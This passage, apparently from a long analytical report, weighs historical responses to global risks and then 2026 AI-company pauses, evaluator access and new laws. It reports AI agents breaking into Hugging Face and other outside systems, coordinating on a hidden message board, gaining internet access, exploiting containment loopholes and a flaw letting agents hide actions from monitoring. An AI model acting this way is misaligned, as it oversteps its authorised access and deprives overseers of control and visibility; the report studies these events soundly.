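It is less certain what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists modelled a world without controls on CFCs and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The team assumed that CFC production would grow by 3% a year for decades. Even without a treaty, governments might well have stepped in once skin cancer became more common, but the CFCs already released would have stayed in the air for decades more.

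Smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year in the mid-1960s. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating it, and the World Health Organization agreed the next year but gave the campaign very little money. It restarted the campaign in 1967 with a proper budget. Its teams also learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating whole populations. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

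The smallpox campaign after 1967 cost about $300 million, and the infected countries paid roughly two-thirds of it. The United States had been spending around $150 million a year to keep the disease out, so two years of its savings would have covered the full cost. The campaign worked, but it is unclear how much sooner it ended smallpox than national vaccination would have, since Europe and North America had already eliminated the disease that way.

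Y2K is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations began repairs only in the mid-1990s. Very little went wrong in 2000. One English hospital miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women, and the United States lost some of its spy satellite data for a few days.

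The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because countries that had done little, such as Italy, came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and bought programs that someone else had already fixed. Both could be right if banks and power companies had to repair their systems in advance and most other organisations could have waited to see what broke. Either way, each company's repairs mainly protected that company, so Y2K is weak evidence of how institutions respond when they can free ride on others' efforts.

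### Two asteroid targets

The asteroid searches make a useful comparison because NASA, with Congress overseeing both, succeeded at one and failed at the other. According to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, the House science committee asked NASA in 1994 to catalogue within ten years all the comets and asteroids over 1 kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA set up an office for the work four years later. I-Connect007's *NASA Approves Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope to Continue Development* reports that NASA met the goal, at 90%, in 2010. That was about six years late by the committee's timetable, but NASA did the job cheaply, with a search budget of only $4 million as late as 2009.

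In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could destroy a city. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that there are about 25,000 of these objects. Twenty years after the law passed, NASA and its partners had found 44% of them, as *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) reports from a House hearing.

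An audit published by SpaceRef blames the failure on NASA, which "consistently underfunded" the search. Amy Mainzer, who leads the project to build a new space telescope, told Congress that astronomers lacked sufficiently sensitive instruments, according to Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. These explanations are mostly the same, because many small asteroids are too dark to spot from the ground, and the remedy, a space telescope that detects their heat, costs far more than $4 million a year.

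Mainzer's telescope, NEO Surveyor, entered preliminary design in June 2021. That was fifteen years after it was first proposed and six months after the deadline it was supposed to help meet, according to the National Space Society's *NEO Surveyor*. A near miss may have sped up the project. In July 2019 astronomers spotted an asteroid only a day before it passed at a fifth of the distance to the Moon, and two months later NASA decided to go ahead with the telescope. NASA then cut the project's planned budget in 2022, which delayed the launch. The telescope should now launch in late 2027 and, with other searches, reach the 90% target ten to twelve years later, almost two decades after the deadline.

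The incentive view can explain the difference fairly well. Asteroids over a kilometre wide hit the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. If such an impact killed a quarter of all Americans, finding and deflecting the asteroid would save about 16,500 American lives a century in expectation. At Shulman and Thornley's low figure of $7 million per life, that is worth about $115 billion. A century of searching at the 2009 budget would cost $400 million, though an actual deflection would cost more.

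Objects of about 140 metres hit the Earth roughly once in 20,000 years, a 1-in-200 chance per century, and the United States covers only about 2% of the Earth's surface. If a direct hit killed a million Americans, a high estimate since most land is thinly populated, prevention would save an expected 100 American lives per century, worth $700 million. NASA has committed to a cost of about $1.2 billion for the telescope. The benefit to the whole world is some fifty times larger, so the telescope is worth its cost globally, but perhaps not for the country paying for it. Missing the second target may therefore not have been a failure by the strict national standard. It also wasn't a failure to deal with a large risk, since an asteroid of that size would devastate a region, not the world.

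This doesn't settle the matter in favour of incentives, because the second task was also much harder. There are only about a thousand large asteroids, and they are brighter than the smaller ones. Schubert's list of reasons for sleepwalking into disaster includes problems that turn out to be technically harder than people first thought, and the search for the smaller asteroids fits that description. Neither explanation accounts for public opinion. In 2023, 60% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, a larger share than for any other item in the survey's list. Wiener would have expected much less interest in a disaster that nobody alive has seen.

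### A treaty that one side broke

Governments had known since at least the First World War that disease could be a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but let countries develop and store them. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme, partly because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose and partly because germ weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors.

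The Soviet government then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug business. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The outside world learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the violation in 1992.

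The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman explained the lack of checks by saying that the powers "didn't care much about bioweapons", whereas the nuclear and chemical treaties did have verification and worked. His explanation fits the United States better than the Soviet Union, which would hardly have hidden such a large programme for two decades if it hadn't cared about these weapons.

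Shulman also noted that the convention allows defensive research that is about as dangerous as offensive research. He thought the equivalent for AI would be an international statement of safety principles that everyone signs and nobody enforces, while each country keeps building AI. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

It is unclear how much the Biological Weapons Convention has prevented. No country has carried out a confirmed large-scale attack with biological weapons since 1945, and nearly every country has joined the convention, which may have kept some from starting a programme. It did not stop the Soviet Union, the one country that badly wanted the weapons. Armies also dislike weapons that are slow, depend on the wind and can infect their own troops, and if that was the main reason for their restraint, the convention prevented little.

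### Counting the cases for and against each view

The responses to ozone depletion, smallpox, Y2K and large asteroids went well, while those to climate change and the Soviet programme went badly. The response to nuclear proliferation falls somewhere in between. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but the global stockpile once reached about 70,000 warheads and is still around 12,000.

The cases on this list contradict a general rule that institutions fail. Smallpox is especially strong evidence against the law of continued failure, because the World Health Organization ran a weak campaign for eight years and then, with more money and a better method, a very good one. Bensinger may still be right that AI is harder than any of these risks, but the list provides little evidence for that claim.

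The incentive view fits the record best. In the successful cases, at least one rich country or company stood to gain by acting, regardless of what others did. Barrett would have expected trouble with climate change and with a biological weapons treaty that required rivals to trust each other without verification. Smallpox is the exception. The United States had a strong incentive to pay for eradication in 1959 but waited years before contributing much money. The Soviet Union, which had already eliminated the disease at home, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and it's not obvious what it gained in return.

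Ozone and Y2K support Schubert and Barnett's view. The ban on CFC sprays came even earlier than their view requires, before any damage was visible. Climate change is harder for them to explain. Scientists have given clear warnings for over forty years and the damage has been visible for at least twenty, yet annual emissions are still about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Schubert lists free riding among his exceptions, which keeps climate change from refuting his theory but concedes that Barrett's explains this case. Two trends partly support Schubert. The UN Environment Programme's projection of warming this century under current policies fell from over 3°C at the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement to 2.8°C in 2025, and solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s. The main dispute about the climate counterfactual is how much of that price drop came from subsidies and how much would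 have happened anyway.

Karnofsky's idea that a poor response may be enough to avoid catastrophe fits nuclear weapons best. No country has used one in war since 1945, despite accidents, false alarms and several crises. The idea also fits biological weapons, where the response was poor and no catastrophe followed. But humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for the idea, because anyone alive to examine the record would observe it.

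### Why the list can't give a base rate

These cases are not a random sample, and at least three things distort the count, so they don't show that institutions handle large risks well about half the time.

Writers pick cases because of how they turned out. Kokotajlo asked Soares's critics for the best examples of governments acting sensibly, which makes failure look rarer than it is, while collecting material for a book on disasters makes it look more common. The seven cases here come up often in arguments, so they probably overrepresent both famous successes and famous failures. They leave out dangers that governments handled neither very well nor very badly.

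Averted disasters also tend to look like false alarms. Suppose institutions averted six of ten real dangers and mishandled the other four, and there were also ten false alarms. The true failure rate is 40%. If people forget the six averted disasters or dismiss them as hype, only the four failures remain and the rate seems to be 100%. If they count the ten false alarms as successes, it seems to be 20%. Y2K could be an example of either mistake, depending on whether Quiggin is right. Sleepwalk bias in forecasters would add to the confusion by producing more warnings that don't come true.

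The last distortion can only make institutions look safer than they were. If a danger had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so the record always shows zero failures to prevent human extinction. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the anthropic shadow in 2010.

The size of the effect depends on a philosophical question. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careless with nuclear weapons and have a 50% chance of dying out by now, while the other half are careful and always survive. Two-thirds of the surviving worlds are careful ones. Someone who treats survival as ordinary evidence will raise the chance that our world is careful from 50% to 67%, while someone who thinks observers were bound to find themselves alive, whatever the risk, will leave it at 50%. When Ngo asked about this in 2021, Shulman called such claims "always dumb", and Yudkowsky and Soares also declined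 to rely on them.

Conclusions drawn from humanity's survival may be too quick, but only for disasters that would have left nobody to record them. Failure to deal with smallpox, Y2K or an asteroid large enough to destroy a city would have left many witnesses, so the evidence from those cases doesn't have this problem. For nuclear war and engineered diseases, which might kill everyone, near misses and smaller accidents are better evidence than survival, because people live through them and write them down.

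### Technologies that nobody pursued

Restraint is easy to overlook, since a machine that nobody built leaves few traces. Grace's group, AI Impacts, has tried to find examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or risks to other people. By October 2023 it had investigated three:

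| Technology | Estimated value given up | Why people held back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion a year, and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
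| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | For COVID-19, $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards take the blame for harm in a trial but not for delay |

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that slowing a valuable technology out of caution is common. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Few countries pursue genetically modifying humans, even though no treaty stops them, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

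AI Impacts' collection of cases of technological restraint is good evidence against the claim that anything profitable gets built, but much weaker evidence that institutions respond well to danger. In at least two of the three cases investigated, the estimates suggest that people were too cautious and that many died as a result. An ethics board that would let thousands die from delay rather than put one volunteer at risk is failing to weigh harms against benefits, as is a government that ignores pandemics. The collection also can't show how common restraint is, because AI Impacts searched for examples of it. CFCs, nuclear weapons and human genetic engineering are among the plausible cases it lists but hasn't investigated.

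Much of the restraint was also local. Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power while France kept it, and Italians and Germans still got what they wanted, which was no reactors at home. A country that gave up dangerous AI would not be protected in this way if its neighbour kept building it. When someone suggested that public fear might slow AI, Yudkowsky pointed to human genetic engineering, where he thought fear had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and pushed the research into other countries. He thought opportunistic officials might use public fear of AI to argue that their own government must build it first.

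Grace's best point, which doesn't depend on the list, is that people have no more reason to build a machine that would kill them than to build any other useless machine. The economic pressure to build it comes from people who don't believe it would kill them, or who expect to benefit before it harms them.

### Whether AI is harder to restrain than the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Ngo, who worked on AI governance, used the history of nuclear weapons to challenge Yudkowsky's pessimism. He imagined Yudkowsky in the 1930s predicting that thirty years after the first bomb, anyone would be able to build one in their back yard, because governments weren't competent enough to prevent it. Ngo admitted he would have had no good answer at the time. Yudkowsky granted that things had gone "really surprisingly well",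 and said AI was almost the only thing he was this pessimistic about.

Yudkowsky gave three main reasons for the exception. The first is that AI earns more money as it becomes more capable, while bombs earn nothing. Ngo objected that nuclear power is also quite profitable. Yudkowsky replied that you can keep building reactors without reaching a point where the next one ignites the atmosphere. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* added that a company can train and release an AI model within a year and probably break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to regulate AI than they did nuclear power.

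Nobody knows what level of AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would be more hopeful if the button that destroys the world were clearly labeled. By contrast, everyone knows roughly what a nuclear bomb does and how much enriched uranium it takes. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments support him, since groups could avoid a loss when they knew the threshold but nearly always failed when it was very uncertain.

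His third reason is that software keeps improving. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind that bombs need, and a weapon usually requires raising that share to about 90%. *Governability by design* explains that this enrichment is a long and expensive process. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants. Governments could watch AI chips in the same way, but better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Ngo cited an OpenAI figure that the computing needed for one standard task had fallen 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 230 in seven years. Yudkowsky thought the great powers could cope with this for a while if they controlled all the chips used for training. He worried more about a completely new method, which would require them to control individual processors.

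Ngo expected people to find more ways to control AI as they learned how it works, as they did with nuclear weapons once they understood enrichment. Yudkowsky didn't accept that a complicated technology is easier to control just because it has more parts, although he agreed that the narrow supply chain for chips might help.

In a comment on So8res's post, Mau guessed that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. The history does suggest it was harder than Yudkowsky's account allows. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan all had the engineers to build a bomb and looked into it. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The technology also got easier as better centrifuges replaced the enormous plants of the 1940s and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold the designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, the number of nuclear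 states has risen by only three or four since 1970. People still dispute how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves, since American security guarantees and threats kept several of these countries from going further. But uranium alone can't explain the result, which also took decades of persuasion and coercion.

Mau also suggested that a clear warning shot would give the United States and China strong reasons to discourage risky AI elsewhere. The nuclear record makes this kind of success plausible, because the superpowers stopped other countries from getting the bomb while they kept building their own. But Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries themselves to stop. The nearest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, in which two rivals each promised to give up a weapon and one of them secretly made more. Inspectors would at least find a large datacentre easier to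 spot than a germ weapons factory that looks like a vaccine plant, but only until better software makes large datacentres unnecessary.

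## How AI companies responded to evidence of danger

Hubinger and Shah expected a warning shot to work mainly through AI companies, because a company can stop its own training whenever it likes, while a treaty restrains it from outside. Thomas Larsen, who expressed a similar idea in the same discussion of So8res's post, estimated an 80% chance that a warning shot would lead people, especially AI researchers, to put more into alignment and be more careful about making AI more capable. If that happened, he gave a 70% chance that it would produce a safe AI in time, which makes 56% overall.

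Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, split a similar question into different steps. He gave a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a disaster into a good outcome, which multiply to less than 1%. Most of the gap between his estimate and Larsen's comes from the last step, because Larsen thought a large shift of effort would probably be enough, while Lifland thought very few plans would work.

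Larsen also expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment. Habryka doubted this and offered to bet against it. The events of 2026 can help settle disagreements like this one, but not the disagreement about how much effort is enough.

### Why a company might ignore a warning it believes

Competition can make a company careless even if its managers understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

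A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The parameter µ is high when skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* on average. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams therefore choose *s* = µ/(*en*), where the gain equals the loss, or complete safety if that number is above 1.

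With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. With only two teams and the same values of µ and *e*, both would take every precaution. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe.

Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose every team can see the others' capability, *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team could win only by dropping all precautions, and its AI would then certainly cause a disaster, so the leader chooses 0.4. With a lead of only 0.1, it would choose 0.1.

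The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

There are exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. When skill matters little (low µ) and enmity is also low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

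The teams in this model already know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is and take it anyway, so they would learn nothing new from a warning shot. In the example with five teams and a 60% risk, each team's result is worth 0.08 on average, but it would be worth 0.2 if all five agreed to take every precaution. A warning can therefore help if managers have underestimated the danger, or if it makes rivals more willing to agree on limits. Otherwise the model gives little reason to expect a change.

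### From a withdrawn promise to the first pauses

Anthropic had already revised its responsible scaling policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy resembles the model, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The Next Web described the change as a way to keep pace with competitors.

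Anthropic acted more cautiously than its new policy required. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

The clearest warning was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. OpenAI then reviewed its agents' actions, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

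OpenAI had missed an earlier warning sign. By OpenAI's account, its agents had caused an outage in one of its internal systems by 4 July. The security team treated this as an ordinary security problem, fixed the weaknesses it had found and let the tests resume. Rebuilding the system also happened to erase a message board the agents had been using to share information. Staff didn't yet see what the board implied about containing the agents. The break-in at Hugging Face followed about a week later.

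After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said in its August post that it had wanted time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, and that OpenAI claimed to have "incurred great cost". OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

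Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to block internet access and have teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

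On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving it is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause in training, because OpenAI gave up a product it was almost ready to sell.

| What the company held back | When | What happened next |
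|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Summer | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic described the stop on 31 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Late September | Resumed on 1 October |
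| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | Still on hold in early December |

The pauses that had ended by December were all short, and the evidence that the repairs worked comes mostly from the companies. On 22 October the nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, another outside group, described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had checked this.

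### Promises that depend on rivals

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI research could soon become largely automated and progress too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down, explaining that each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, as in the race model.

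John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and hoped it would "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought no fire alarm would ever create such common knowledge about AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan also signed the letter, so each company could see that senior people at its rivals shared the worry.

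Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek a safety agreement with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development.

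AI companies could easily agree to slow down if everyone else did, because the promise required nothing of them until the others acted. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that any of the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. They also reported that OpenAI would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Waiting could be expensive, though companies postpone stock market listings for many reasons.

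Just before the essay appeared, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. Kahn (2026) reported this in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, along with Pachocki's hope that the industry would slow down.

Anthropic had promised to carry out the first of Amodei's three steps whether or not its rivals did. On 18 September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. There were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would also be paying its own evaluator, and that it admitted money from a common fund or the government would be better.

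Anthropic went further on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started giving a METR team employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data and the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

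METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, so this arrangement avoids the worst problem with Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. But both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought a lot of control over what outside reviewers could publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI hadn't yet presented a plan when Anthropic let METR in, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, in the French edition of Tom's Hardware.

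If evaluators such as METR report how fast a company is progressing, its rivals learn how close the race is and may take fewer precautions, a side effect that the race model describes. However, the model covers only knowledge of capability. If evaluators also report which precautions each company takes, rivals can check whether the others are keeping to an agreement.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

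On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. If so, Anthropic went further than Hubinger and Shah predicted, because it acted without waiting for a new warning about that model.

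Along with the delay, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also paused some launches. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them.

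Moving staff is among the most convincing of these acts because those people can no longer work on the next product. Larsen predicted a similar but larger change, a shift of most of a company's resources. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people since its founding, so transferring a few hundred at most would fall well short of that.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training start, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October as a business risk, before presenting it in November as an act of responsibility. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. METR's staff might now be able to confirm the dates, if they choose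 to report them.

The delay hasn't visibly hurt Anthropic's business. The company released new versions of two models on 9 November and raised $81 billion in its stock market debut ten days later. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, but we can't tell from the rise what they thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

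The delay also looks small compared with how much AI development has sped up. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly because AI was helping with the work. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far that year as in the year before. The delay probably slows progress less than that, because the company's smaller research projects are continuing.

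Critics who want a longer halt partly approved of Anthropic's position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal.

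*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against a full pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because good candidates want to work for a responsible company.

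RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defended this position with an example. In it, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic wins the race and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic alone stops, the chance is 60%, but if it continues and has an even chance of winning, the chance rises to 70%.

But the example assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If the extra competition lowers both figures by 15 points, continuing brings the chance down to 55%, and stopping is better. Each company can also believe it is the careful one, in which case they all keep going. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company racing to the top on safety encourages others to race to superintelligence as well. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts short-term disadvantages for safety.

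### Where managers stopped, and why they resumed

OpenAI's first response in July closely resembled Yudkowsky's story. In the story, managers carry on after an ambiguous warning sign because they have no fix and rivals are close behind, and the sign then disappears. OpenAI's staff repaired the obvious fault, restarted the tests and accidentally erased the message board. Unlike the managers in the story, they had a fix, but it addressed the outage rather than what the agents had been doing.

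Later events fit his prediction less well. OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed one without a specific incident to respond to. Competition didn't prevent any of this. Hubinger was right that a warning could change companies that already took the danger seriously, and they changed more than their public statements.

The reasons for resuming are more compatible with Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training in October after improving its security and cutting off internet access. Those measures make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't show that it has stopped trying. If a model remains inclined to escape but its attempts become less visible, managers will have less reason to stop next time. However, OpenAI did ask agents to attack its defences to find further weaknesses, rather than waiting for the signs of danger to go away.

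Some employees wanted to go further than their managers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A limit that every company must observe puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than one it adopts alone. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to follow the rules and start-ups couldn't.

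Yudkowsky also predicted that if one company held back, another would take the lead. There is little evidence for that so far. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's plan, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. That suggests Google wasn't slowing its releases while Anthropic delayed its training, but it reveals little about how carefully Google tested the models.

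Companies that haven't had a serious incident of their own may draw a different lesson. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can "also feel the risks". Thorbecke thinks these developers are closer to the risks than Xu implies. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already exploited a loophole in the environment meant to contain it during a cybersecurity test.

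## How governments responded to AI danger

The official measures that encouraged Barnett in 2023 mostly didn't last. In July of that year, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the safety promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. President Biden's executive order followed in October and, according to *Reactions to the Executive Order*, required companies working on advanced AI to share their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Executive orders need no vote in Congress, so a president can quickly issue one or cancel a predecessor's.

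Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 led to more summits, but their purpose changed. An early assessment, *On the UK Summit*, found a lot of talk relative to the amount of action, but still called the meeting well worth holding. MeriTalk reports that the Bletchley declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi instead stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The most lasting result of Bletchley is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, which still tests new models but can't stop a company from releasing one.

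### Laws that bind developers

The European Union has the broadest AI law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or ordering it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

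An amendment delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as choosing whom to hire. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment came into force six days earlier and moved them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The delay didn't affect the duties on the most capable models, which are more relevant to extinction risk than the delayed rules are.

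California's law on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois also requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

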